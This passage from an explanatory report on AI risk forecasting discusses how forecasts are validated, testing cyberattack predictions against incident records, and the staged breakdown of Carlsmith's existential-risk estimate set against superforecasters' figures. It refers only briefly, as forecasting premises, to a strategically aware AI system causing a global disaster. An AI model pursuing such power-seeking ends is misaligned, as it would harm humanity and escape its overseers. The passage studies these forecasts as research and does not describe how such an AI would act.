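The first compares them with the measured time people took to solve each task. The second and third check that the answers make sense, and the fourth compares one set of judgments with another. None of the four compares a forecast of AI's effect with later attacks. The baseline relies on data about real attacks, but fitting a model to past data isn't the same as predicting new data.

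*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that few people know both AI and a particular area of risk well, and that studies with human experts are expensive. Participants therefore found it promising that simulated experts' estimates correlate strongly with those of human experts or with known baselines. But the report also mentions research in which language models were unreliable in some respects when they supplied starting probabilities, and it recommends using them in a structured process such as a Delphi study.

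Cyberattack models could be tested much sooner than Carlsmith's premises. Attacks happen every year, so researchers could publish forecasts of how often a type of attack will occur, how often it will succeed and how much it will cost, then compare them with the next year's incident records. Those records are incomplete, because many victims don't report attacks and investigators often can't tell whether the attacker used AI. But a rough check would show whether the predicted increases were too large or too small.

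### What the stages are good for

An estimate built from stages can be useful even if its product is no more accurate than a direct forecast, because the stages can show where forecasters disagree. Carlsmith's overall estimate was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. Their estimates for the individual premises show that they expect similar chances of a trillion-dollar disaster but disagree about whether humanity would recover from it. Debating how governments respond to disasters would therefore be more productive than debating when advanced AI will arrive.

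Murray and colleagues likewise say they published uncertain numbers so that other experts could say exactly which ones they dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for the reasons behind disagreement more directly, by bringing together 22 forecasters and AI experts who disagreed about the risk.

Breaking a forecast into stages also lets readers calculate in advance how it should change with news. If Carlsmith's first premise comes true, the original estimate rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. It rises to 9.9% after the second, 25% after the third and 38% after the fourth. The estimate should rise further if each premise that comes true also makes the remaining ones more likely than Carlsmith assumed.

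Governments have another reason to care about the reasoning behind an estimate. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a state that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of open AI models, owes them a justification they can reasonably accept. The essay argues that the probabilities in the policy debate don't meet this standard, though it doesn't object to such forecasts as academic research. Splitting an estimate into premises doesn't make the number reliable enough, but it gives the people affected specific claims to challenge. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that policymakers don't have to ask experts for a probability, and recommends other ways of describing uncertainty when there is so little evidence.

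People can locate their disagreements this way only if they interpret the premises in the same way. Carlsmith warns that the premises aren't precise enough for a prediction market. One of the superforecasters gave two answers because "strategic awareness," part of the definition of a dangerous system, could mean two things. Before comparing numbers, each person should therefore describe one borderline case that would make the premise true and one that wouldn't.
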